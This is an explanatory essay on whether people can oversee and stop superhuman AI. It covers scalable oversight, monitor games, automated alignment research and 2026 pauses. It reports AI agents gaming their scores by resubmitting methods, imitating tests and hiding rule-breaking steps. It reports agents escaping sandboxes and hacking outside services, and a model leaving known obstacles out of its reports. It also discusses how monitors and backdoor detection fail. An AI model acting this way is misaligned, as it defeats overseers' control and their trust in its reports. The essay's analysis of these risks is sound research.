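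Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every possible text from ordinary language into Lean. A mathematician can still compare one paper with one Lean file, and *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), a study of the proofs in Euclid's *Elements*, suggests a way to make that easier. It splits each written proof into parts and formalises it piece by piece, so that the formal proof has to follow the written argument instead of merely reaching the same conclusion.

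How much the mismatch matters depends on what people need. An engineer who only needs to know that a theorem is true can rely on a correct statement with a valid Lean proof. A mathematician who wants to use the same method on another problem has to understand the argument, and AI can produce proofs much faster than people can understand them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. Seven weeks after the announcement, mathematicians were still trying to understand the solution. In October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but kept the text private. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct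 before releasing it.

### Work that has no proof checker

Most of the work that would matter for a singularity is harder to check than mathematics, and even an ordinary written proof at research level is difficult to check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of ten problems, notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

Research judgement is even harder to check. If a laboratory takes a machine's advice to spend a year on one question instead of another, it has to wait a year to see how the chosen question turns out, and it never learns how the other would have gone. A reviewer can assess whether the machine's reasons make sense. But if the machine has better judgement than the reviewer, some of its best recommendations will look wrong, so the reviewer's agreement will be a poor measure of their quality.

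Luck makes it hard to tell good strategic advice from bad. Suppose a good adviser's plans succeed 60% of the time and a bad adviser's 40%. An observer who starts with no opinion would need to see about 36 plans play out, on average, to be 95% sure which adviser they had. A company makes few decisions as big as a new training run, and it makes each one under different conditions.

A long report can mislead even if a reviewer checks it carefully. Suppose a report makes 1,000 factual claims and the reviewer checks 50 at random. If 100 of the claims are false, the reviewer is almost certain to catch at least one. If only five are false, the sample has a 77% chance of containing none of them. Spot checks therefore tend to expose careless work but often miss a few well-placed falsehoods. They also can't detect omissions, because a missing fact is not among the claims to sample.

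### Borrowing help from machines

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker judge, human or machine, supervise a stronger system. Most are designed to turn a hard judgement into an easier one.

In a debate, two strong models argue before a weaker judge:

1. The organisers put a question to both models and assign them opposite answers.
2. The models present their arguments and then rebut each other over several rounds.
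3. The judge reads the transcript and picks the answer that was better supported.
4. If the models are in training, the winner gets the reward.

In the long report, one model would defend the text and the other would look for faults. If the critic says that claim 417 is false and cites the evidence, the judge has to check only that claim. The critic can also bring up facts that the report leaves out. Debate relies on lies being harder to defend than the truth. It would fail if the two models worked together to fool the judge, or if a falsehood had a simple argument in its favour and the truth needed one that the judge could not follow.

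In a chain of AI checkers, people check a model that is only slightly more capable than their existing tools. Once they trust it, it checks a somewhat stronger model, which then checks the next. Each check only has to cover a small gap in ability, but every check has to be reliable, because a bad model that passes will be used to check the next one.

A weak judge can play a smaller role by labeling training data. The judge marks a large set of answers as right or wrong, with some mistakes, and developers train a strong model on those marks, hoping it will learn the rule the judge was trying to apply and not the judge's errors. If the judge is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are random, the model has no pattern of errors to learn and may do better than 80%. But if the judge consistently marks confident answers as right, the model will learn to sound confident. Researchers at OpenAI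 tried this method in 2023, training GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. On language tasks, GPT-4 clearly outperformed the weaker model but did worse than when it was trained on correct labels. The researchers could see this because they had the correct labels, which nobody would have for work beyond human ability.

### Success rates with a weaker judge

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on debate and on chains of checkers. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to catch bad behaviour, and a usually stronger opponent they called Houdini. They measured both with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

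1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where d is Houdini's lead in skill at that particular game. With equal skill the Guard wins half the time. If Houdini leads by 200 points the Guard wins 24% of games, and at 400 points it wins 9%.

The same formula shows when a chain of checkers helps. Suppose people want to supervise a model 400 points above the one they trust, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. In one version of the game, equally capable players have even chances. In the other, the rules favour the Guard by 400 points, for example because it can demand evidence.

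| Links in the chain | Even game: each link | Even game: whole chain | Guard favoured: each link | Guard favoured: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 24% | 6% | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 36% | 2% | 85% | 52% |

In the even game, extra links make things worse, because each link adds a chance of failure that outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps. In the game that favours the Guard, two links are better than one, but four are worse than two. A chain therefore helps only with tasks where checking is already easier than cheating, and even there, too many links make it worse.

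Engels and colleagues then had language models play four games, and estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability if the chain had the best possible number of links:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two models is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, as a group of villagers, which player is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
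| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a short program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company over five simulated months | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest figure of the four but is the least useful, because a judge who tossed a coin would get 50%. A result of 51.7% means the judge learned almost nothing. In the other games, random guessing almost never wins. As the gap widens, success rates generally fall further, and in debate they level off at about 50%.

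The trends within the games are more encouraging for debate. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did not get better at fooling them. In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable Guards improved only slightly. The stronger attackers succeeded more often because they were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, not because their backdoors were harder to spot.

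These figures do not predict how the systems of 2026 would perform. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and they deceived because the experimenters told them to. Engels and colleagues concede that their backdoors were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people. In Wargames, another language model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, so the result is better evidence about storytelling than about computer security. The judges in all four games were also models.

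Experiments with human judges have given better results for debate. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, which Engels and colleagues cite, people answered questions about a story they had not read. They got about 60% right without help and 88% right after reading a debate between two models that had the text. But the debaters' advantage was access to the story, which the judges could have understood if they had read it. Quotations from a text would not make up for the advantage of a machine with better judgement than any person.

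Small failure rates matter more when the check has to be repeated. Engels and colleagues give a formula for a series of checks in which a single failure would mean permanent loss of control. If people had a 10% chance of missing a problem in each new generation of AI, the chance that they had caught every problem would drop below half at the seventh generation, which would arrive sooner if AI improved faster.

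### Automated researchers that people can check

An experiment from August 2026 shows how much people can delegate when they have a good test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The automated researchers worked on ten known failures, such as deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

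For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score on three to five public tests. It then tried to improve on that score. Chen and colleagues kept one test hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

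Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the best automated method did better, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers could not test and improve their ideas, whereas each automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the best of so many also inflates the score. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation moved each score by about two points, the highest score would be about five points too high.

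People had chosen tests in advance to measure whether the methods worked, so no one had to judge whether the methods were clever or understand why they worked. Chen and colleagues chose this kind of problem partly for that reason. They cite a warning that flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's mistakes pass on alignment tasks that are hard to supervise. Their results therefore support automation where people can already measure the failure, but are not evidence that people could check a machine's answer to a question such as how to supervise a superhuman system.

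Even with good tests, some agents cheated. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs, detected cheating in 2.4% of them, or about 38, and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data to imitate the tests, or hid a step that broke the rules. A person might have missed most of this, because the agents produced far more methods than anyone could rerun. One AI monitor therefore read the code for violations, and another compared the code with the agent's paper and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. The Navier–Stokes paper lacked this safeguard. The monitor that read the code also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have had the same blind spots as the agents, and the 2.4% includes only the cheating it recognised.

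Other monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitoring this reasoning is less reliable for GPT-6 Astra than for the previous model.

### When a human approval still carries information

An outsider can learn something from an approval only if the reviewer would probably have rejected bad work. Suppose 10% of a machine's submissions are faulty. One reviewer approves 95% of the sound submissions and 20% of the faulty ones, so about 2% of the work she approves is faulty. A second reviewer also approves 95% of the sound submissions, but he approves 80% of the faulty ones, so about 9% of the work he approves is faulty. A third approves everything, which leaves the share at 10%, and an outsider who sees only the signed approvals cannot tell the three reviewers apart.

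A reviewer who rejects very little of a machine's work may be missing faults, or the work may be nearly all sound. A company can test its reviewers by planting known faults among the submissions, without saying which ones they are, and counting how many the reviewers catch. It should run the test at the usual pace of work, because a reviewer who catches 45 of 50 faults with a day for each may catch only 10 with five minutes for each.

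It also matters what the reviewer is vouching for. In an earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI said that its model had generated the arguments but that the company took responsibility for their correctness. People can vouch for a theorem with a valid Lean proof after reading the statement and its definitions, and for a new training method after seeing the result of a test that they designed and the machine never saw. A convincing explanation from the machine is not enough to vouch for a research strategy, because it mostly shows that the machine can write convincing explanations.

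Planted faults test reviewers only on mistakes that somebody understands well enough to plant. A mathematician can change a sign in a proof to see whether a colleague notices, but nobody can plant a mistake that only a superhuman strategist would recognise. If the machine's real mistakes are subtler than the planted ones, a reviewer's score will probably overstate their ability to catch the real ones.

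## Judging whether people could keep up with machine help

People who cannot follow a machine's work might still stay in the loop by becoming more capable, either by working with machines as partners or by changing their own brains. Researchers have tested partnership in hundreds of experiments. Changing the brain is mostly untested, because nobody has yet made a healthy person more intelligent with a brain implant.

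### Vinge's easier road and Kurzweil's merger

In 1993, Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was easier than building a machine mind, and that it was already under way. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. He thought amplification needed no single breakthrough, because every improvement in how people find or share information adds something to natural intelligence.

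One of his proposals was to let teams of people and computers play in chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost everyone, but he saw little work on how a player might use that power to play even better. Admitting computers to tournaments had helped AI research, and he hoped mixed teams would do the same for intelligence amplification. He also wanted decision software that took guidance from its users as well as giving them answers.

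Kurzweil expects a more radical version, in which people add computing power to their brains with implants and microscopic robots until the artificial part does most of the thinking. People would then become the superhuman minds themselves, rather than being left behind by a separate species. In *The Singularity Is Near* he writes that the intelligence that emerges "will continue to represent the human civilization". This claim depends partly on his definition of "human", which includes such minds even if nothing biological remains in them. Anyone who refused the implants or could not afford them would still fall behind.

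Vinge doubted that using machines to amplify human intelligence would be safer, partly because people have evolved to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an amplified person.

### How long people could help a chess engine

In 1998, a year after losing to the computer Deep Blue, world champion Garry Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player using a chess engine, a program that analyses positions and suggests moves. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov described the aim as a synthesis of the best of man and machine. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Both players had a machine to calculate tactics, so Kasparov's superior calculation no longer gave him an advantage.

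In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament that any combination of people and computers could enter. Several grandmasters took part with strong machines, but two American amateurs with three computers won. Kasparov, quoted in *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, said they were especially good at directing their engines to examine positions in depth. He concluded that weak players with a good method could beat both a strong computer alone and strong players who used their computers badly. People began to call such mixed teams centaurs. Skill as a centaur was unrelated, or even negatively related, to skill at ordinary chess.

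Chess engines kept improving. In late 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat the leading engine, Stockfish, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, but in September 2020 a new version of Stockfish also used a neural network to evaluate positions, and it ran on ordinary laptops. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) puts the new version about 130 rating points above the previous one, which corresponds to an expected score of about 68% against it.

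Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move, and their international federation lets them use any engine. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes an earlier game in which the engines of the time recommended castling, which would have left him a pawn ahead in an ending that his opponent could draw. Edwards worked out that a rook move led to a different ending that he could win, although the win was too many moves ahead for the engines to find.

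By the time he won the 32nd world correspondence championship, such chances had almost disappeared. He finished with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. In another game he manoeuvred for 37 moves to get his opponent to advance one pawn, but only drew. Strong tournaments now regularly end without a win. An engine playing alone had already won a freestyle tournament in 2017, where the best centaur came third.

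Chess may understate how much people can add. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) reports that about 95% of games between top engines end in draws. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a human-engine team with perfect judgement could rarely beat a top engine. Research has no comparable limit. The formal evidence is also thin. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) sorted the chess research into 84 groups of related papers and found only seven that measured whether people and AI do better together.

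People could still improve on chess engines' play for perhaps two decades after an engine first beat the world champion. A machine that is better than any person can therefore still benefit from human help, but only for a time, and presumably for less time in fields where machines improve faster.

### Pairs compared with the better partner

A person may do better with AI than without it and still add nothing to what the AI can do alone. To find out whether the person adds anything, an experimenter has to measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had all three measurements. They expressed each difference in performance as g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

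On average, the human-machine pairs did better than people alone but worse than the better partner alone. The pairs beat both partners when the person was the better one (effect size g = 0.46), but did worse than the machine alone when the machine was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the pattern. The participants, the screen layout and the accuracy of the AI were the same in both:

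| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine. On the hotel reviews, participants working alone did little better than chance, so they had no good basis for deciding when to overrule the machine.

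Most of these experiments used older AI, such as programs that classify images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, with 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set:

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pair and person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair and the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

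The newer studies therefore confirm the main result. The second comparison is less certain than the first, because only 54 of the experiments behind the 2026 figures also tested the AI alone. Without eight unusual experiments, the figure changes from −0.35 to −0.20 but remains clearly negative. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain.

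Both analyses compare a person and machine working together with whichever of the two does better alone, but outside an experiment people may not know in advance which one that is. For a hospital that does not know whether its doctors or its software are more accurate, using both together may be sensible even if one alone would do better.

Trials in medicine have had mixed results. In one from 2024, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The doctors gained almost nothing from having access to a tool that did better on these cases than they did. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a second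 trial, in which GPT-4 raised doctors' scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case.

Adding a weaker person to a stronger machine usually makes the results worse, but not always. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students each diagnosed three cases. Those with a language model got 77.5% right, compared with 32.4% for those without it, and they also beat the model alone. Three cases per student are not many, but the result shows that a novice can sometimes improve a better machine's results.

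People may also contribute variety. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), mixed groups of people and AI agents reached an average top score of 88 on a creative search task. Groups that used only one AI model reached about 65, and groups that combined two different models reached 73, so variety among machines explains some, but not most, of the mixed groups' advantage.

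In *CentaurEval* (2025), people working with coding agents solved programming tasks that neither could solve alone. The AI was Claude Sonnet 4, which had trouble interpreting complex requirements. Later models may need less help with that, in which case human partners would stop improving the results, as happened in chess.

### What might make pairs work better

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think human–AI pairs could do better than the 2024 analysis suggests. They reviewed its 74 papers and found that a typical participant had one session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no information about which answers were correct, and so could not learn when to trust the machine.

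Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants got feedback on the right answers. In those conditions, human-AI pairs tended to do slightly better than the better partner alone, but the evidence was too uncertain to establish a difference. Explanations from the AI seemed to help only when people also got feedback. The effect size (g) was −0.31 with explanations but no feedback, and 0.3 with both. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so Berger and colleagues call for trials that do.

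Feedback requires someone to know the right answer. A radiologist can learn from later biopsies which of the software's warnings were justified, but advice on strategy can seldom be checked so clearly. So feedback, which seems to improve how people and machines perform together, is hardest to get for the work in which machines are furthest ahead.

Another approach is to give the person and the machine separate parts of the task. In the 2026 analysis, pairs that divided the work did better than those that did not, although the studies differed in other ways too. Only three experiments in the 2024 set assigned the parts in advance. In more than 95% of the systems in that set, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Dividing the work is already common in AI laboratories, where people choose the questions and agents write the code. It helps as long as people are better at some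 part of the work, but a superhuman machine would, by definition, be far better at nearly all of it.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. It can lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The opposite mistake is to reject good advice out of distrust. Both mistakes lower the score that a person and machine achieve together, and correcting one can easily increase the other.

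An example with invented numbers shows why both mistakes get harder to avoid as machines improve. A machine answers 1,000 questions and gets 80% right. A reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong answers but also replaces 5% of the right ones with wrong ones. She fixes 80 answers and spoils 40, so together they get 84% right.

The next version of the machine gets 95% right. If the reviewer is as careful as before, she fixes 20 answers and spoils about 48, so the pair gets only about 92% right. The machine now leaves her fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. At these rates, she improves the result only while the machine is right less than 89% of the time.

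A colleague with complete automation bias would accept all 1,000 answers and score 95%, better than the careful reviewer. A company that compared only average scores would prefer him, although he would also accept any answer that was dangerously wrong. An average counts every error equally, but if one of the 20 errors that the careful reviewer caught would have caused a disaster, her lower score might be well worth it. However, she might miss such an error. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that people and AI may make the same mistakes because they rely on the same literature, data and assumptions.

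The joint score of a person and a machine can therefore rise even after the person has stopped contributing. To detect this, a company could run the machine alone on the same tasks and count how often the person corrects a wrong answer. If the pair always scores the same as the machine alone and the person never changes anything, the person is in the loop but has no effect on the answers.

### Connecting brains to computers

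Engineers could try to improve the person instead of the partnership between person and computer. Someone who works with a computer has to read its output and type or speak a reply. A brain interface, which carries signals between the brain and a computer, could bypass the eyes and fingers, but this would help people keep up only if their eyes and fingers are what slow them down.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated that human thought proceeds at only about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist, for example, produces about ten characters a second, and each character of English carries only about one bit because a reader can guess much of a text from what came before. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in other activities,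 including video games and memory contests. The senses take in roughly a billion bits a second, so the brain must discard nearly all of that information before a person acts.

Vinge thought that even 100 bits a second would be very useful to stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second. At 10 bits a second, a person would need almost 28 hours to process what that connection could deliver in one second.

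The implants that people have now are much slower than that. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, reported in 2024 that its first volunteer could control a cursor by thought at 8 bits a second, and by January 2026 it had enrolled about twenty people in its trials. In a 2023 study at Stanford University, an implant turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of normal conversation. These devices restore abilities lost to illness or injury, but they do not make anyone think faster. Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits a second, and suggested that he could just as well use a telephone.

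The estimate of 10 bits a second covers only the choices that show up in what a person does, and leaves out unconscious processing such as keeping one's balance. It also applies only to brains as they are now. An implant that did some of the thinking itself could exceed that rate, as Kurzweil expects, but the extra thinking would happen in the machine. The biological brain would still need time to take in the conclusions and agree to them.

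### Copying the brain

Brain emulation, also called uploading, would avoid this limit by replacing the biological part. Engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to record its cells and connections, then build and run a computer model of how they work together. A sufficiently accurate model would remember, reason and choose as the original person would. It could also run on faster hardware, so an uploaded researcher might keep up with a machine that thought thousands of times faster than a living person.

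Kurzweil estimated that an upload might need 10^19 calculations a second, a thousand times as many as a general model of human intelligence, and expected the technology to exist by about 2040. Brain scanning is still far from what an upload would need. In October 2024 scientists published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. Emulating a brain would also take more than a wiring diagram, which leaves out much of what determines how each cell responds.

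In *The Singularity*, Chalmers discussed whether an upload, even a perfect emulation, would be the same person or only someone very similar. He compared two cases that point to opposite answers.

In the first, engineers scan a man's brain without damaging it and start the upload. The man is still in the laboratory and the upload is somewhere else. They can have different experiences from then on, so it seems natural to say that the man is the original and the upload is someone new. If so, destroying his brain during the scan would not turn the upload into him, and he would die even though a copy would remember his life.

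In the second case, engineers replace 1% of his brain each month with a computer circuit that does the same job. He stays awake and notices no difference. After 100 months, no biological part of his brain is left. It is hard to name a month in which he stopped existing, so it seems natural to say that he survived. But the final system could be identical to the upload in the first case.

Chalmers thought gradual replacement was the safer way to upload, though he did not claim to have settled the matter. He wrote that he would be happy to upload himself that way if the alternative was staying in an increasingly slow biological body.

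If uploads are the people they came from, uploading would be one way for humans to keep up and stay in the loop. If they are copies, minds descended from humans would keep up while the humans died or fell behind. An upload might also change a great deal once it could revise its own mind. Vinge asked what fellow feeling it could have, after growing into a far greater mind, with the person it had once been.

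### Whether people could still supply the goals

The main objection to the idea that people with biological brains could keep up by using machine help is that the brain would become the bottleneck as the machine's share of the thinking got faster. A competitor that removed the biological part would be faster, so keeping it would need to bring some benefit that justified the delay.

The best reply is that people might stay in the loop to decide what the work is for. Stating a goal takes far less information than doing the work. A page of instructions has about 3,000 characters, or about 3,000 bits, since English text carries roughly one bit per character. At 10 bits a second, a person could convey it in five minutes. Similarly, a company's owners can set its direction in a few meetings a year although they could not do its engineering, and the engineers keep working between meetings.

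Having a slow brain therefore doesn't necessarily prevent a person from setting a machine's goals, but knowing what to ask for is harder. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory learned too late what his instructions led to. People who set goals for a superhuman machine would need to see the consequences early enough to revise the goals, which takes some understanding of the work.

The people in charge would probably ask the machine to explain the options. Suppose it offers two plans for the next ten years, each with a one-page summary. They can read both summaries and pick a plan in ten minutes. But if they cannot check the summaries or think of a third plan, the machine has already made most of the decision by choosing which two plans to show and how to describe them.

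## Judging whether people would keep the power to stop

People who understand what a machine is doing and can switch it off may still leave it running. Stopping means losing money, customers or influence, and whoever stops first bears most of the loss.

### The argument from competition

Vinge (1993) wrote in *Technological Singularity*, a version of his symposium essay, that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He thought each advance offered such great advantages that research would continue even if every government understood the danger and was in deadly fear of it. He thought people could still influence how the Singularity starts, since they are free to set the initial conditions and small actions can have large effects, but he admitted that the right action may not be clear.

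The mechanism needs only two companies. Suppose North and South sell competing AI systems, and each uses its latest model to build the next. A generation takes 30 days of machine work, and then people spend 10 days examining the new model before they approve it, so each company produces nine generations in a 360-day year. If North drops the approval step, it produces twelve. With a 10% improvement per generation, North's system is a third better than South's by the end of the year, and South's customers start to leave. South can keep its approval step and shrink, or drop it too. If South drops it, the companies are level again, but nobody examines either company's models.

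As with any slow human step, the pressure to cut the examination grows as the machines get faster.

With invented yearly profits, in billions of dollars, the choice looks like this:

| | South keeps approval | South drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| North keeps approval | North 10, South 10 | North 5, South 15 |
| North drops approval | North 15, South 5 | North 10, South 10 |

Whatever South does, North earns 5 billion more without the approval step, and South faces the same choice.

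One writer in *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity* replied that a "simple resistive term", meaning glitches, power failures and the anger of everyone left behind, can always slow a runaway. That may be true, but these problems would slow both North and South, so neither would have less reason to drop the approval.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to whole societies. It describes how people could lose control even if no machine seizes power and AI never makes a sudden leap.

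In their account, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without people. About 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law voluntarily, so even an autocrat has to keep enough of them content.

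If machines did the work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to care what citizens want. People would also have less deliberate control, because a strike achieves nothing if the employer doesn't need the strikers, and consumers without wages have little to spend. Companies that profit from replacing people could use their wealth to sway laws and public opinion in favour of replacing more. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to fall behind firms that leave decisions to AI. They also expect people to stop training for jobs that machines may soon take, which would make the replacement easier.

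People might not notice much at first, because they could get richer while their share of decisions shrank. In a more extreme scenario, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities even as the economy booms.

This argument about incentives includes no estimate of how much influence people lose as their work becomes less necessary. Pensioners do little paid work but have considerable political influence in democracies because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still depend on younger workers. Countries that depend largely on oil revenue are a closer comparison. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens little say, but Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, remains one. Strong institutions may therefore outlast some of the incentives that helped to create them.

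*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A gradual loss of power should also give people more time to react than a sudden one. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could notice the problem and still fail to coordinate, because losing either economic or political power makes the other harder to use.

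People might also hand over control because they think machines would use it better, an idea Zvi Mowshowitz calls "handoverism" in *Being Against Handoverism*. He quotes an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, which says that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems, and that executives elsewhere object. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has rejected the idea. Rivals also have an interest in spreading such a story. Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who says that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. Her account is second-hand, but it is what we would expect from the two-company example.

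### What could change the sums

The profit table leaves out the cost of failures. Suppose that dropping approval brings a 10% chance each year of an accident that does $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $10 billion a year. If North had to pay for all of it, dropping approval would gain it $5 billion and cost it $10 billion, so it would keep its examiners. If North pays only 30% and the rest falls on other people, its expected cost is $3 billion, so North still gains by dropping approval. Both companies then drop it and earn $7 billion each, instead of the $10 billion each would earn if both kept it.

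In this example, a company keeps its examiners if it bears more than half of the damage. Liability law, insurance and the fear of losing customers all increase the share it bears, but they are least effective for the largest accidents, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

A state can change the companies' incentives by fining them for skipping approval. In the 30% case, an expected fine of just over $2 billion a year would make both companies keep approval. If the law binds both, neither has to fear a less careful rival at home. Vinge's argument is therefore stronger between countries than within one.

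Societies have chosen slower options before. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, and researchers largely held off until scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Drug companies spend years on clinical trials even though every month of delay costs them sales. But the DNA pause was short, little money depended on the experiments at the time, and the law requires drug trials.

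Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, reports that American specialists in competition law fear a collective slowdown by AI companies could count as an illegal agreement between competitors.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, an isolated software environment used for testing, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI did not name the other four, according to Fortune (2026). According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI expected them to stay inside the sandbox.

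OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced the pause in August, smaller training runs had resumed but its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that meeting stricter security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, said at the end of August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

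In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. It used teams of agents to look for other ways out, and they found many. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It now trains its frontier models without internet access, and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

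OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

These decisions are good evidence against Vinge's claim that competition always wins. Two rivals gave up training time, and one of them gave up a product, when no law required it. The decisions are much weaker evidence that people would stop a dangerous system in time. OpenAI's August and September pauses both followed escapes that had already happened, and together they lasted 25 days. OpenAI itself decided what to stop and when to resume. As far as OpenAI has reported, none of the models tried to prevent the pauses, so they show little about whether people could stop a machine that resists.

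OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after shelving its predecessor, GPT-6.1. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian report, OpenAI widened its monitoring because of the model's risk ratings, which include "High" for self-improvement. One earlier concern partly remains, since the new model leaves known obstacles out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did, though it may still be an improvement on GPT-6.1.

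A promise to stop later counts for less than an actual pause. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, Semafor reported. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, which is South's reasoning in the example.

### From a shared call to a proposed law

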